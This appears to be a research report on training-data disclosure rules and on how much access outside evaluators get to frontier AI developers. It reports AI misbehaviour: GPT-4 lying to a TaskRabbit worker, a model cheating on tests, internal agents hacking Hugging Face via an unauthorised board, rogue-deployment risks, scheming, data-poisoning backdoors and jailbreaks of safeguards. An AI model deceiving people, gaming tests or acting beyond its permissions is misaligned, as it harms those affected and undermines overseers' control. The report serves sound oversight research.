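Training data can also reveal where a behaviour came from. While testing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic's staff were alarmed when early versions repeated details from a fictional scenario about how Anthropic had trained them. The staff traced this to about 150,000 transcripts in the pre-training data, which came from a published experiment on deceptive AI. The behaviour still needed fixing, but knowing its source made it much weaker evidence that the model had developed deceptive aims by itself. An outside tester would have seen the same answers but could not have traced them to the transcripts.

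Che and colleagues found that models that had "unlearned" hazardous biology recovered much of it after a little fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues instead removed such material from the training data before training small models from scratch. These models resisted relearning it during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of hazardous text, although they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. A low score on a hazardous biology test is therefore more reassuring if the model was never trained on the material, but only someone who can inspect the data can confirm that the filter worked.

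### What the European template asks

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the required form, which covers every stage of training.

| Field | What the developer must give | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
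| Model and overall data | Model name, release date, latest data, languages, types of content and one of three size bands for each medium | Exact size and the mix of sources |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each one above 3% of the public data in its medium | Names of smaller datasets |
| Licensed data | Whether there is any, and in which media | Who supplied it and what it contains |
| Other private data | Names of the main datasets if publicly known, otherwise a general description | Names that aren't publicly known |
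| Data collected from websites | Crawlers (the programs that collect pages), their behaviour, dates, kinds of site and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The remaining domains and all individual pages |
| User data | Whether the developer used conversations or data from its other services, and which services | Amounts and examples |
| Synthetic data (AI-generated) | Names of the models that wrote it if they are on the market, and information about any others | Amounts and the text itself |
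| Other sources | A description, for example of scanned books or examples written by staff | Names and amounts |
| Processing | How the developer respected publishers' opt-outs and removed illegal content | Details of internal methods |

Smaller companies need list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

These thresholds suit a publisher checking for large-scale copying, but they hide most of what matters for safety. The highest size band for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens". A developer that used 10 trillion tokens from public datasets could leave any dataset of up to 300 billion tokens unnamed. A benchmark might contain only 100,000 tokens, so the summary would not have to name it. Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found in 2025 that 250 planted documents could install a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and a summary this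 coarse would not reveal them.

The field on removal covers content that is illegal in the EU, such as child sexual abuse material and terrorist content, but a virology paper or a working software exploit is often legal. The Commission also excludes data choices made to improve a model's abilities. A developer could therefore complete the form correctly without mentioning whether it had filtered out dangerous biology content.

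The Commission designed the template mainly to help people enforce their rights. Of the five purposes it lists, copyright comes first, data protection second and scientific research fourth. Under the Act, the summary should be "generally comprehensive" and not "technically detailed". The AI Office, which enforces these rules, will not check whether a developer used a particular work.

The Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped and used protected content from a domain missing from the list. This could help people who write tests, since the owner of a benchmark posted online could ask whether a developer had used it. But developers may refuse, and a researcher investigating someone else's test would have a weaker claim to an answer.

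### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published

The duty to publish a summary of training content took effect on August 2, 2025, a year before the AI Office could enforce it. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Most of the largest developers have since published some. The AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group behind that paper, keeps a running tally called *GPAI Training Transparency*, which counts 80 summaries and lists 46 models that seem to need one but have none. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated, is among the 46, though the group accepts that a summary for a related model might legally cover it.

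Three of the summaries are OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family.

| A researcher's question | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3 Pro family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which public datasets? | Common Crawl | Common Crawl, plus unnamed datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face | None named |
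| Which websites? | Types, such as research repositories and government resources | Types, plus ".com, .org, and .net" | Educational, government, legal and research sites |
| How recent? | "Some data" from no later than August 6, 2026 | "Some data" from up to July 2026 | Knowledge cut-off in January 2025, with possible later updates |
| Which models wrote synthetic data? | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among others | Unnamed, some of them never released | Gemini 3 models, perhaps with internal ones |
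| How did the developer remove illegal content? | Methods that "may include" automated filters, keyword rules and matching against known files | Filtering, scoring, moderation and blocking | Filtering that "may" cover pornography, violence and child abuse material |

A researcher would learn little about whether Astra had seen a particular test. Common Crawl is a huge public archive of web pages, published in dated instalments, and OpenAI doesn't name the instalments it used. If it did, a researcher could search them for the test, though a match would not show whether the page had survived OpenAI's filters. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that most developers leave out which version of Common Crawl they used, and that none had listed the specific sites they crawled. The dates OpenAI gives are only a little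 more useful. A researcher would do well to choose tests written after August 2026, but OpenAI says only that "some data" is from before then, so other data may be more recent. OpenAI also says its crawling began around March 2013, more than two years before the company existed, and doesn't explain why.

Disclosures about synthetic data give researchers the best lead. A model trained on another model's answers may pick up its habits, and GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests. Since OpenAI used GPT-5.6 models to write some of Astra's data, researchers have a reason to look for the same cheating in Astra. OpenAI doesn't disclose which GPT-5.6 model it used or for what, so a researcher who found a similarity would still need to rule out other explanations, such as similar rewards in training. Outsiders can't make this comparison for Anthropic, because the models it uses to generate synthetic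 data are unreleased. Anthropic does disclose that it may train on its employees' use of internal models, so behaviour inside the company could influence later models.

None of the three companies says how much hazardous biology or hacking material is in the data, or estimates how much unwanted material got past its filters. Google's single document covers at least eight models, so researchers can't use it to explain why two of them behave differently. OpenAI describes the filtering of smaller public datasets in the same words for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Astra, so researchers can't tell from that description whether the filters changed.

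The AI Accountability Lab graded training-data summaries for transparency and usefulness. Astra got C+ and D+, Opus 5 got C and D+, and the Gemini family got C+ and C. These grades measure how well a summary follows the template and helps people exercise their rights, so they are a poor guide to its value for safety research. Blankvoort and colleagues gave Bria, an image-model company that uses only licensed data, an A for usefulness, but noted that the template requires relatively little information about such data.

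Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026. Enforcement could get developers to name their main domains and datasets, but not to publish a filter's error rate, because the template doesn't cover error rates.

### California's shorter law

California's AB 2013, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires anyone offering Californians a generative AI system released in 2022 or later to describe its training data online (*Civil Code section 3111*). The description must cover the datasets' sources or owners, general size, copyrighted and personal content, collection dates and synthetic data. It must also say whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why. This could include the removal of dangerous but legal material, which the European field on illegal content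 does not cover.

In practice the law requires less detail. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* notes that legislators did not define the "high-level" summary they asked for and provided no compliance mechanism. They wrote the law for consumers. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, its sponsor, Jacqui Irwin, wanted them to be able to compare AI systems and judge whether to trust them. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* describes the company's systems together and lists sources a safety researcher could have guessed: public data, partners' data, material from users and trainers, and synthetic data.

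### Datasets anyone can search

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, publishes the training data for its OLMo models as well as the weights, code and checkpoints. A researcher can search the data for a test question and count how often it appears. In 2025 the institute released OLMoTrace, which compares a model's answer with about 4.6 trillion tokens of training text. Within seconds, it finds long passages of the answer that appear word for word in the data, prioritises the most distinctive ones and shows the documents that contain them.

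A match shows that the passage was in the model's training data, but not that this document produced the answer. The same words may appear in many other documents, or the model may have generated them without copying. The tool also misses paraphrases and translations. To show that a document caused a behaviour, researchers would ideally retrain the model without it and see whether the behaviour disappears. OLMo's openness makes that possible, but retraining takes so much computing power that it is practical only for small models or short stretches of training.

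Open data also lets outsiders check claims that harmful material has been removed. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B, a public list of links to billions of images that developers had used to train image generators. He found 3,226 entries that he suspected were child sexual abuse material, and outside organisations confirmed many of them. LAION, the non-profit that compiled the list, withdrew it and published a cleaned version the following year. No outsider could run that search on the data behind Astra, Opus 5 or Gemini. But open data also carries a danger, because anyone who had downloaded the original list still had the links.

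OLMo models are weaker than the leading commercial ones, and their developers collect and filter data differently. Researchers can use OLMo models to learn how training data shapes behaviour in general, but not to find out whether Claude was trained on a particular test.

### Why developers keep the data secret

Lawsuits are an obvious reason for developers to keep their training data secret. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books, and Reddit sued the company over scraped comments. A developer that names its sources gives potential plaintiffs evidence. Legal risk explains the secrecy but does less to justify it, because the EU requires summaries of training data partly to help people with good claims bring them.

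The competitive argument is stronger, because a rival could reuse the recipe for a dataset. The European Commission accepted this argument when it decided not to require developers to disclose the exact mix of data. Privacy matters too, because training data can include users' conversations and personal details from the web, and publishing it would expose people without their consent.

Disclosure can also help attackers. A list of everything a developer removed as dangerous would show someone planning a biological attack what to read. Knowing which sites the developer crawls would help someone plant harmful text there. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues calculated in 2023 that an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of two large image datasets for $60 by buying expired web domains.

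All these objections apply to publishing the data or a detailed recipe, but they are much weaker against publishing a number, such as the share of known hazardous documents that a filter missed.

Even a complete list of what is in the training data would not answer every question researchers have. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that disclosure mandates will not bring accountability while the practices, standards and reasons behind AI systems stay hidden. This is right about filtering, because researchers need to know what the developer counted as dangerous and how much useful science it was willing to remove along with it. The argument matters less for contamination, because finding the test questions in the data is usually enough.

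### Searching without publishing

A developer can let an evaluator search the training data without handing it over. The evaluator can check for contamination by splitting each test question into short, overlapping runs of words and asking the developer how many appear in the data. If the questions are secret, the evaluator can first turn each run into a hash, a string of characters that is hard to reverse. The developer then hashes its own data the same way and compares the strings. Hashing protects unusual wording well, but the developer could identify common phrases by guessing them, hashing the guesses and looking for matches. An enclave would protect both sides better. EleutherAI's work with OpenMined showed that outsiders can query a private training dataset through controlled software.

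Exact matching would miss reworded questions, so the evaluator should also ask for a search by meaning and inspect the closest results under supervision. The search must cover post-training data too, because a few thousand examples resembling a safety test could change the model's score on that test without making the model safer elsewhere.

Test authors can make it easier to check whether a model was trained on their test by putting a canary, a unique random string, in every file they publish. Developers can use the canary to keep the files out of training, and an outsider who gets a model to reproduce it has good evidence that the model was trained on one of them. A model's failure to reproduce the canary proves little, because people often copy the questions without it.

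Claims that dangerous material has been filtered out need a different check. The evaluator could have specialists label a random sample of the filtered data and estimate how much hazardous material remains. If they found none in 3,000 documents, they could be 95% confident that the true share was below about one in 1,000. A dataset of a billion documents could still contain nearly a million hazardous ones, so the evaluator would also need targeted searches for the most dangerous topics. The developer could publish the estimate and keep the documents private.

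## What access have evaluators been given in practice?

For most of the period since 2023, developers of commercial models gave outside evaluators a nearly finished model a few weeks or days before its release, and the evaluators tested what it could do. Outside evaluators have seldom searched the training data or read a developer's internal records. The arrangement began to change in 2026, when METR staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic from the inside and, in November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations whose staff would work within the company.

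### Testing shortly before release

In early 2023 ARC Evals (now METR), then a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, tested whether early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could earn money, copy themselves to new computers and keep running without human help. The models could not do this reliably, although GPT-4 did get a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps out bots, by claiming to have poor eyesight. OpenAI acknowledged in its report on GPT-4 that ARC Evals could not fine-tune the model and never had access to the final version, which was better in some ways that mattered for these tasks.

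Most of this access then lapsed. The list of evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* has no entries between March 2023 and August 2024, when METR reported on GPT-4o. OpenAI brought in METR and Apollo Research to test that model only after releasing the text version. In 2024 METR's staff corrected a common belief that METR officially oversaw all the leading companies. They said that the companies' willingness to share access limited the work more than METR's own capacity or expertise did.

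The list has 15 entries up to September 2026. METR did 12 of those evaluations in partnership with the developer, either OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered publicly downloadable models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. Most public information about METR's access to new models therefore concerns OpenAI and Anthropic.

OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, it said that outside testers had received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the versions it was considering for launch. The testers included METR, Apollo Research, the security firm Pattern Labs and the British and American institutes. Early checkpoints let an evaluator prepare its tools, but it still has to repeat the important tests on the final version.

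METR had access to o3 and the smaller o4-mini for about three weeks. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, that was less time than METR had spent on OpenAI's earlier o1 model. METR expected more work on drawing out o3's abilities to produce higher scores, so its results were closer to a lower bound on those abilities than to a measurement of them. It also warned that testing a model's abilities before release isn't enough to manage the risks.

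Apollo Research and UK AISI had a week or less to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. A short evaluation can also end without a result, as Apollo's did with Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo got an early version of that model in late January 2026, less than two weeks before the release. Apollo saw no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model's outputs very often included remarks that it was being tested. Because of this, Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments, and it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on schedule.

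### What METR took on trust about GPT-5

In August 2025, METR assessed whether GPT-5, or a somewhat stronger model that OpenAI might soon build, could cause a catastrophe by escaping human control. It estimated GPT-5's time horizon at a little over two hours and concluded that such a catastrophe was unlikely.

METR used an automated review of the model's raw chain of thought and found some direct evidence that the model was not deliberately underperforming, along with many cases of cheating. But for much of what happened in training, METR had only the attestations OpenAI made in response to its assurance checklist.

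An attestation is informative only if the company would have answered differently had the facts been different. A large company has good reason not to lie in a formal answer to an evaluator that may publish it. But an honest employee can still be wrong, because nobody in a company that size knows about every experiment. Some answers also call for judgement. Two careful engineers could read the same records and disagree about whether the training might have taught a model to hide bad behaviour. The attestations made it less likely that OpenAI was knowingly concealing a problem, but they did little to rule out a problem it had missed.

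METR called the review a big step forward, and added that extending the method to more capable models would take considerable work.

### The releases of 2026

Evaluators of OpenAI's models now see more than they did in 2025. For GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, METR had access to the "railfree" version and accounts of internal incidents, as well as the model's reasoning. Apollo Research tested the same model for strategic deception, sabotage and "scheming" (covertly pursuing a goal its developers or users did not intend). Apollo compared the finished model with recent OpenAI models and with pre-release checkpoints. METR also evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with Anthropic that September.

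The time evaluators get has not improved as reliably. Apollo, for instance, had little time with GPT-6 Astra. To give an evaluator another month, a company has to delay the release or bring the evaluator in earlier, whereas it can prepare a second version of a model or share the model's reasoning without changing the launch date.

Government institutes have partly avoided this problem by working with the same companies over many months. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had given the British and American institutes prototypes of its safeguards before using them, along with versions of its models that ranged from fully protected to unprotected. The institutes also saw internal documents on how the safeguards worked and the scores that Anthropic's filters gave each message. With these scores, testers could see how close an attack had come to succeeding and adjust it, whereas an ordinary customer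 sees only a refusal. The testers found a jailbreak that worked on many harmful requests, and Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards in response.

OpenAI made similar arrangements. The American institute found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites for its user. An attacker could have combined these flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents to take over the computer the agent was using. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse.

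These are the clearest examples of outside access making a product safer. The institutes were looking for ways to defeat a safeguard, which are much easier to demonstrate than the absence of hidden aims. The public also knows about this work mainly from the companies that invited it, so failures and refused requests are hard to count.

### The case for working inside the company

In 2026 a group of AI agents at OpenAI spent several days hacking Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, and coordinated the attack on an unauthorised message board. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, investigated how the agents had reasoned and worked together. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that August.

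Apollo Research says tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally for weeks or months before selling it. During that time, the model may write the company's code, run its experiments and help train the next model. A model with bad aims could use that position to start unmonitored copies of itself or tamper with its successor.

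Apollo also argues that many risks depend as much on the company as on the model. Suppose two companies run identical models. One records everything its agents do and has staff on call to investigate alarms, while the other watches only some of its agents and lets alarms pile up. An evaluator who tests the models would get the same results at both. To find the difference, the evaluator would need to look at the companies' systems and talk to the people who answer the alarms.

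Evaluation awareness strengthens the case for giving evaluators on-site access. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, records of its ordinary work are better evidence than another test. Those records contain customers' data and trade secrets, so a company is unlikely to send them to an evaluator.

Apollo Research distinguishes several jobs an outsider could do during training. An evaluator could test checkpoints without seeing any training data, or it could inspect what goes into training, such as example conversations, graded tasks and recordings of the model's attempts at them. Or the developer could document its decisions during training, such as adding new data or returning to an earlier version after seeing something worrying. These jobs require different skills, and Apollo suggests that different organisations might do them.

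Apollo points out that some information, such as training data, is valuable to a rival only in bulk. An evaluator who reads a few hundred examples on a company laptop learns very little that a rival could use. A new training technique is harder to protect, because an evaluator could remember the main idea after one conversation. A developer worried about its secrets could therefore share training data fairly freely and be more careful about which meetings an evaluator attends.

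The argument for embedding is persuasive about where evaluators should look, but they may still not see enough. The company chooses which systems to open, and evaluators who work beside its staff for months may come to share their assumptions. Embedding also takes more people than testing does, and there are few specialist evaluators.

### Four companies in four weeks

In November 2025, METR announced that it would periodically assess the risk from each company as a whole, instead of focusing on single models, and combine the results into reports on the industry (METR, 2025).

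METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was the first of these. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and the assessment covers February 16 to March 16. METR asked whether the AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by themselves without any human's knowledge or permission. It also asked how well such a group could survive attempts to find it and shut it down.

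Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving. METR also drew on its own tests, published research and the results of a separate exercise probing Anthropic's defences from inside.

METR organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. "Means" covered the harmful actions the agents could take, "motive" covered whether they might attempt them, and "opportunity" depended on the companies' safeguards. For example, an agent might be capable of copying itself to a spare computer and sometimes inclined to ignore its instructions, but have no opportunity to make the copy because the company tracks every machine. The framework helps because a weakness in a company's safeguards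 matters much more when agents also have the means and motive to cause harm.

In a report published in May, METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. The agents could not have made these deployments highly robust, so a determined effort would probably have shut them down. METR expected the risk to grow within months. Three months after publishing the report, it described the attack on Hugging Face. The attack was the kind of unsanctioned activity METR had warned about, but it does not prove the forecast right, since a group of agents can misbehave together without setting up a lasting deployment of their own.

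The project was the first to let an outsider examine four competitors' unreleased models in the same period, but the examination was limited. Its four weeks amounted to about 20 working days, the EU code's benchmark for evaluating a single model. METR depended heavily on what the companies chose to tell it, and any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so readers learn about the state of the industry but can't tell which company has the most work to do. METR said it tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

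### METR at Anthropic

METR has assessed Anthropic's claims several times in 2026 with different amounts of access, so readers can compare what METR could conclude with each.

In February Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, including the risk that AI would take over much of its research and speed it up dangerously. Part of the evidence was a survey that asked employees how much the models helped them. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey was small and its questions were too coarse. METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. Finding these weaknesses in the argument did not tell METR how fast Anthropic's research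 was actually going.

Anthropic produced a new risk report in August. METR reviewed its section on models that might act against their developers' wishes in important settings, relying solely on the company's internal version of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work relatively lightweight. They began it before Anthropic announced broader access for independent evaluators, and they expect later projects to have different terms.

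The section on automated research got much closer attention. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, or a little more than half a year of one person's work. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the data included employee surveys and scores for unreleased models. However, according to Lorica, METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

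METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR's central estimate is that since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty within one method of analysis. With other methods, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

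When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic may have understated its earlier models' scores, which would make the later improvement look larger than it was, so part of the acceleration would not be real. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

Anthropic's progress could have sped up for reasons other than AI, such as buying more computers. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two, AI accounts for about 0.8 of the extra year's progress. METR saw no obvious bottleneck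 to further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can roughly check the first part of this argument against the public scores of released models, but they can't do the same for the part about AI's contribution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure what to make of it. The 80% is therefore an informed guess by people who saw a lot. It deserves more weight than an outsider's guess but much less than a measurement.

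The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public report from August with the private version. The public report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

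The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but Anthropic had based a safety threshold on such a figure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models in mid-July was low, but also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. A reader of the public report could have doubted Anthropic's conclusion, but only someone with the private figures could see how close the company's own estimate was to the threshold.

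### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its pilots in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16, 2026. It chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that develops tools for examining the inside of AI models. The assessors can use some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, depending on what each project needs, including checkpoints, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems and conversations with engineers. OpenAI wants the work to complement its safety cases, which are written arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

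**Apollo Research** has the largest announced team, six people for four months. If they all work full time, that is two years of one person's work, several times what METR spent at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out the aim of learning whether models try to subvert their own safety training, the training of their successors or the systems that control them. OpenAI's terms, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length, turn this into four claims for Apollo to check:

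- Training did not reward subversion.
- Demanding tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it while working inside OpenAI.
- If a model did plan it, the reasoning would be detectable.

If one claim fails, the failure could be harmless as long as the others hold. For instance, even if training had accidentally rewarded a model for subversion, the model might never have acted on the tendency, and OpenAI might notice its reasoning if it tried. But if the fourth claim fails, the evidence for the third becomes much weaker, because nobody would know what the monitors had missed.

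For the first stage, OpenAI agreed to provide selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, records of changes made during training and behaviour that its monitors had flagged. It also promised computing power and access to researchers who could explain the records. Within three weeks, OpenAI and Apollo disagreed about what this meant. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at another organisation, Nightingale, said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result.

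Finding no reward for subversion in one part of the training would be weak evidence about the rest, since other tasks might reward it. A narrow assessment can therefore find a problem, but it can't support the broad assurance that a safety case needs.

**METR** will study what OpenAI describes as its largest reinforcement learning run to date. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the developer rewards the attempts that score well. The model might learn to cheat during this training, because an attempt that tricks the grader earns the same reward as an honest one. METR will look for misbehaviour, including any that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed.

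METR can query relevant checkpoints, read recordings of the model's attempts in training and testing, and see what the monitors flagged. Within the run under review and the agreed limits, it sets its own priorities and can change its approach as it learns more. If METR suspects that the model learned to fake its results, it can search the recordings for examples and trace the behaviour across checkpoints. This is much more access than it had for its 2025 review of GPT-5, when it had the finished model's reasoning and OpenAI's assurances. The first phase covers only one run, so it leaves out problems that started elsewhere in the model's training. METR and OpenAI also plan a second assessment, which will cover monitoring.

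**Transluce** will examine whether OpenAI's own alignment tests work. If those tests miss deception, manipulation or reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the task intended), good results on them mean little. Transluce's staff will work on site for six weeks from early December, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the models' raw chain of thought. They will also see selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases.

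Transluce can bring some of its own tools and tests. This matters because, to find out what a test misses, an evaluator needs a second way of looking for the same behaviour. Transluce can ask for more access as it goes, but OpenAI decides whether to agree. It says the arrangement isn't comparable to "employee-level" access. The six weeks start in early December and include Christmas and New Year, when many of the people Transluce might want to question will be away. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow this with a broader assessment in early 2027.

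**Goodfire**, by contrast, will analyse the model's internals to help OpenAI monitor training runs, find faults and improve alignment. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, which seems fair. The work may still be useful, but a company that helps to fix a model is in a poor position to judge it independently.

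If Goodfire publishes its methods and error rates, other researchers will learn how well tools for reading a model's internals work when outsiders use them on a leading commercial model.

None of the four appears to have published findings by early December 2026, so the pilots can be judged only by their terms.

### How the engagements compare

The grades below use the scale from black-box to white-box access and from minimal to comprehensive information. "Short" means fewer than 20 working days, and engagements with no clear duration have no grade for time. The grades for the OpenAI pilots are based on what the parties announced.

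Evaluators' access to information has improved more than their access to models. Several can now study incidents and transcripts and talk to staff. Most still work with model outputs, though they now also see the reasoning and more versions of each model. Goodfire is the only one of these outsiders whose announced work centres on a model's internals. The embedded projects also give evaluators more time, though often to study a narrower part of the company.

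| Engagement | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals on GPT-4 and Claude, 2023 | Black-box, early versions | Minimal | No grade |
| METR on o3 and o4-mini, 2025 | Black-box, with early checkpoints | Minimal | Short, about three weeks |
| METR on GPT-5, 2025 | Black-box, with raw chain of thought | Minimal, largely attestations | No grade |
| Apollo Research and UK AISI on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | Black-box | Minimal | Short, a week or less |
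| British and American institutes on safeguards, 2025 | Black-box, with and without safeguards | Substantial on safeguards | Long, repeated over months |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | Black-box, with "railfree" version and raw chain of thought | Minimal to substantial, including incidents | No grade |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | Black-box, internal models with raw chain of thought | Substantial | Four weeks, short for four companies |
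| METR at Anthropic, 2026 | Restricted, mainly scores for unreleased models | Substantial, including interviews | Long, eleven weeks |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from 2026 | Black-box, selected checkpoints and unreleased models | Substantial as announced, narrower according to Apollo | Long, four months |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from 2026 | Black-box, including an internal model, with raw chain of thought | Substantial on alignment tests | Adequate, six weeks |
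| METR at OpenAI, from 2026 | Black-box, checkpoints from one training run | Substantial on that run | No grade |
| Goodfire at OpenAI, from 2026 | Grey-box or white-box | No grade | No grade |

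## Who decides what evaluators may publish?

METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, but readers of their report cannot see most of the evidence behind its conclusions. Before the work begins, the contract between a developer and an evaluator largely settles what the evaluator may publish. It determines who reads the draft first, what the developer can remove and on what grounds, and whether the evaluator may tell readers that material was removed. It can also cover payment and the choice of staff, which may affect a report before anyone redacts it.

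### Veto, redaction and notice

A developer's most direct power over what evaluators publish is a veto. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed, for METR, the part on misaligned models in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Anthropic could block the review or redact any of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes to wording and method in response to its comments. Anthropic deserves credit for that, but an unused veto can still influence a report. Evaluators who know the company can stop publication have a reason to soften or drop a sentence before the company sees it, and there is no record of such changes.

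A redaction right is narrower, because the report is still published with some information removed. For the study of research speed at Anthropic, METR agreed that the company could remove any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used this right and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Bot Mutiny describes the right as unilateral, so METR could complain about a redaction but not refuse it.

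OpenAI's agreement with Transluce is worded more gently. OpenAI receives the report before release and can "request" redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce has editorial control, but it lists these requests among the restrictions on its work and expects that they could keep it from publishing some of its evidence. It can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that process fails, Transluce can go to the committee directly.

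In METR's spring pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits. But the companies still had a good deal of control over what the report could contain, because METR had already written a private report for each company, and each had decided which non-public facts METR could include in the public one.

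| Engagement | What the developer can do | What the evaluator can tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's spring pilot with four companies | Remove or anonymise non-public information about itself, or leave without notice | Which redactions METR considers highly relevant to its conclusions |
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment section | Veto the review or redact any part | That Anthropic removed nothing |
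| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic | Redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic did so, whether it affected the findings, and which kinds of evidence METR could not discuss |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Request redactions and bar results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI granted or declined, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |

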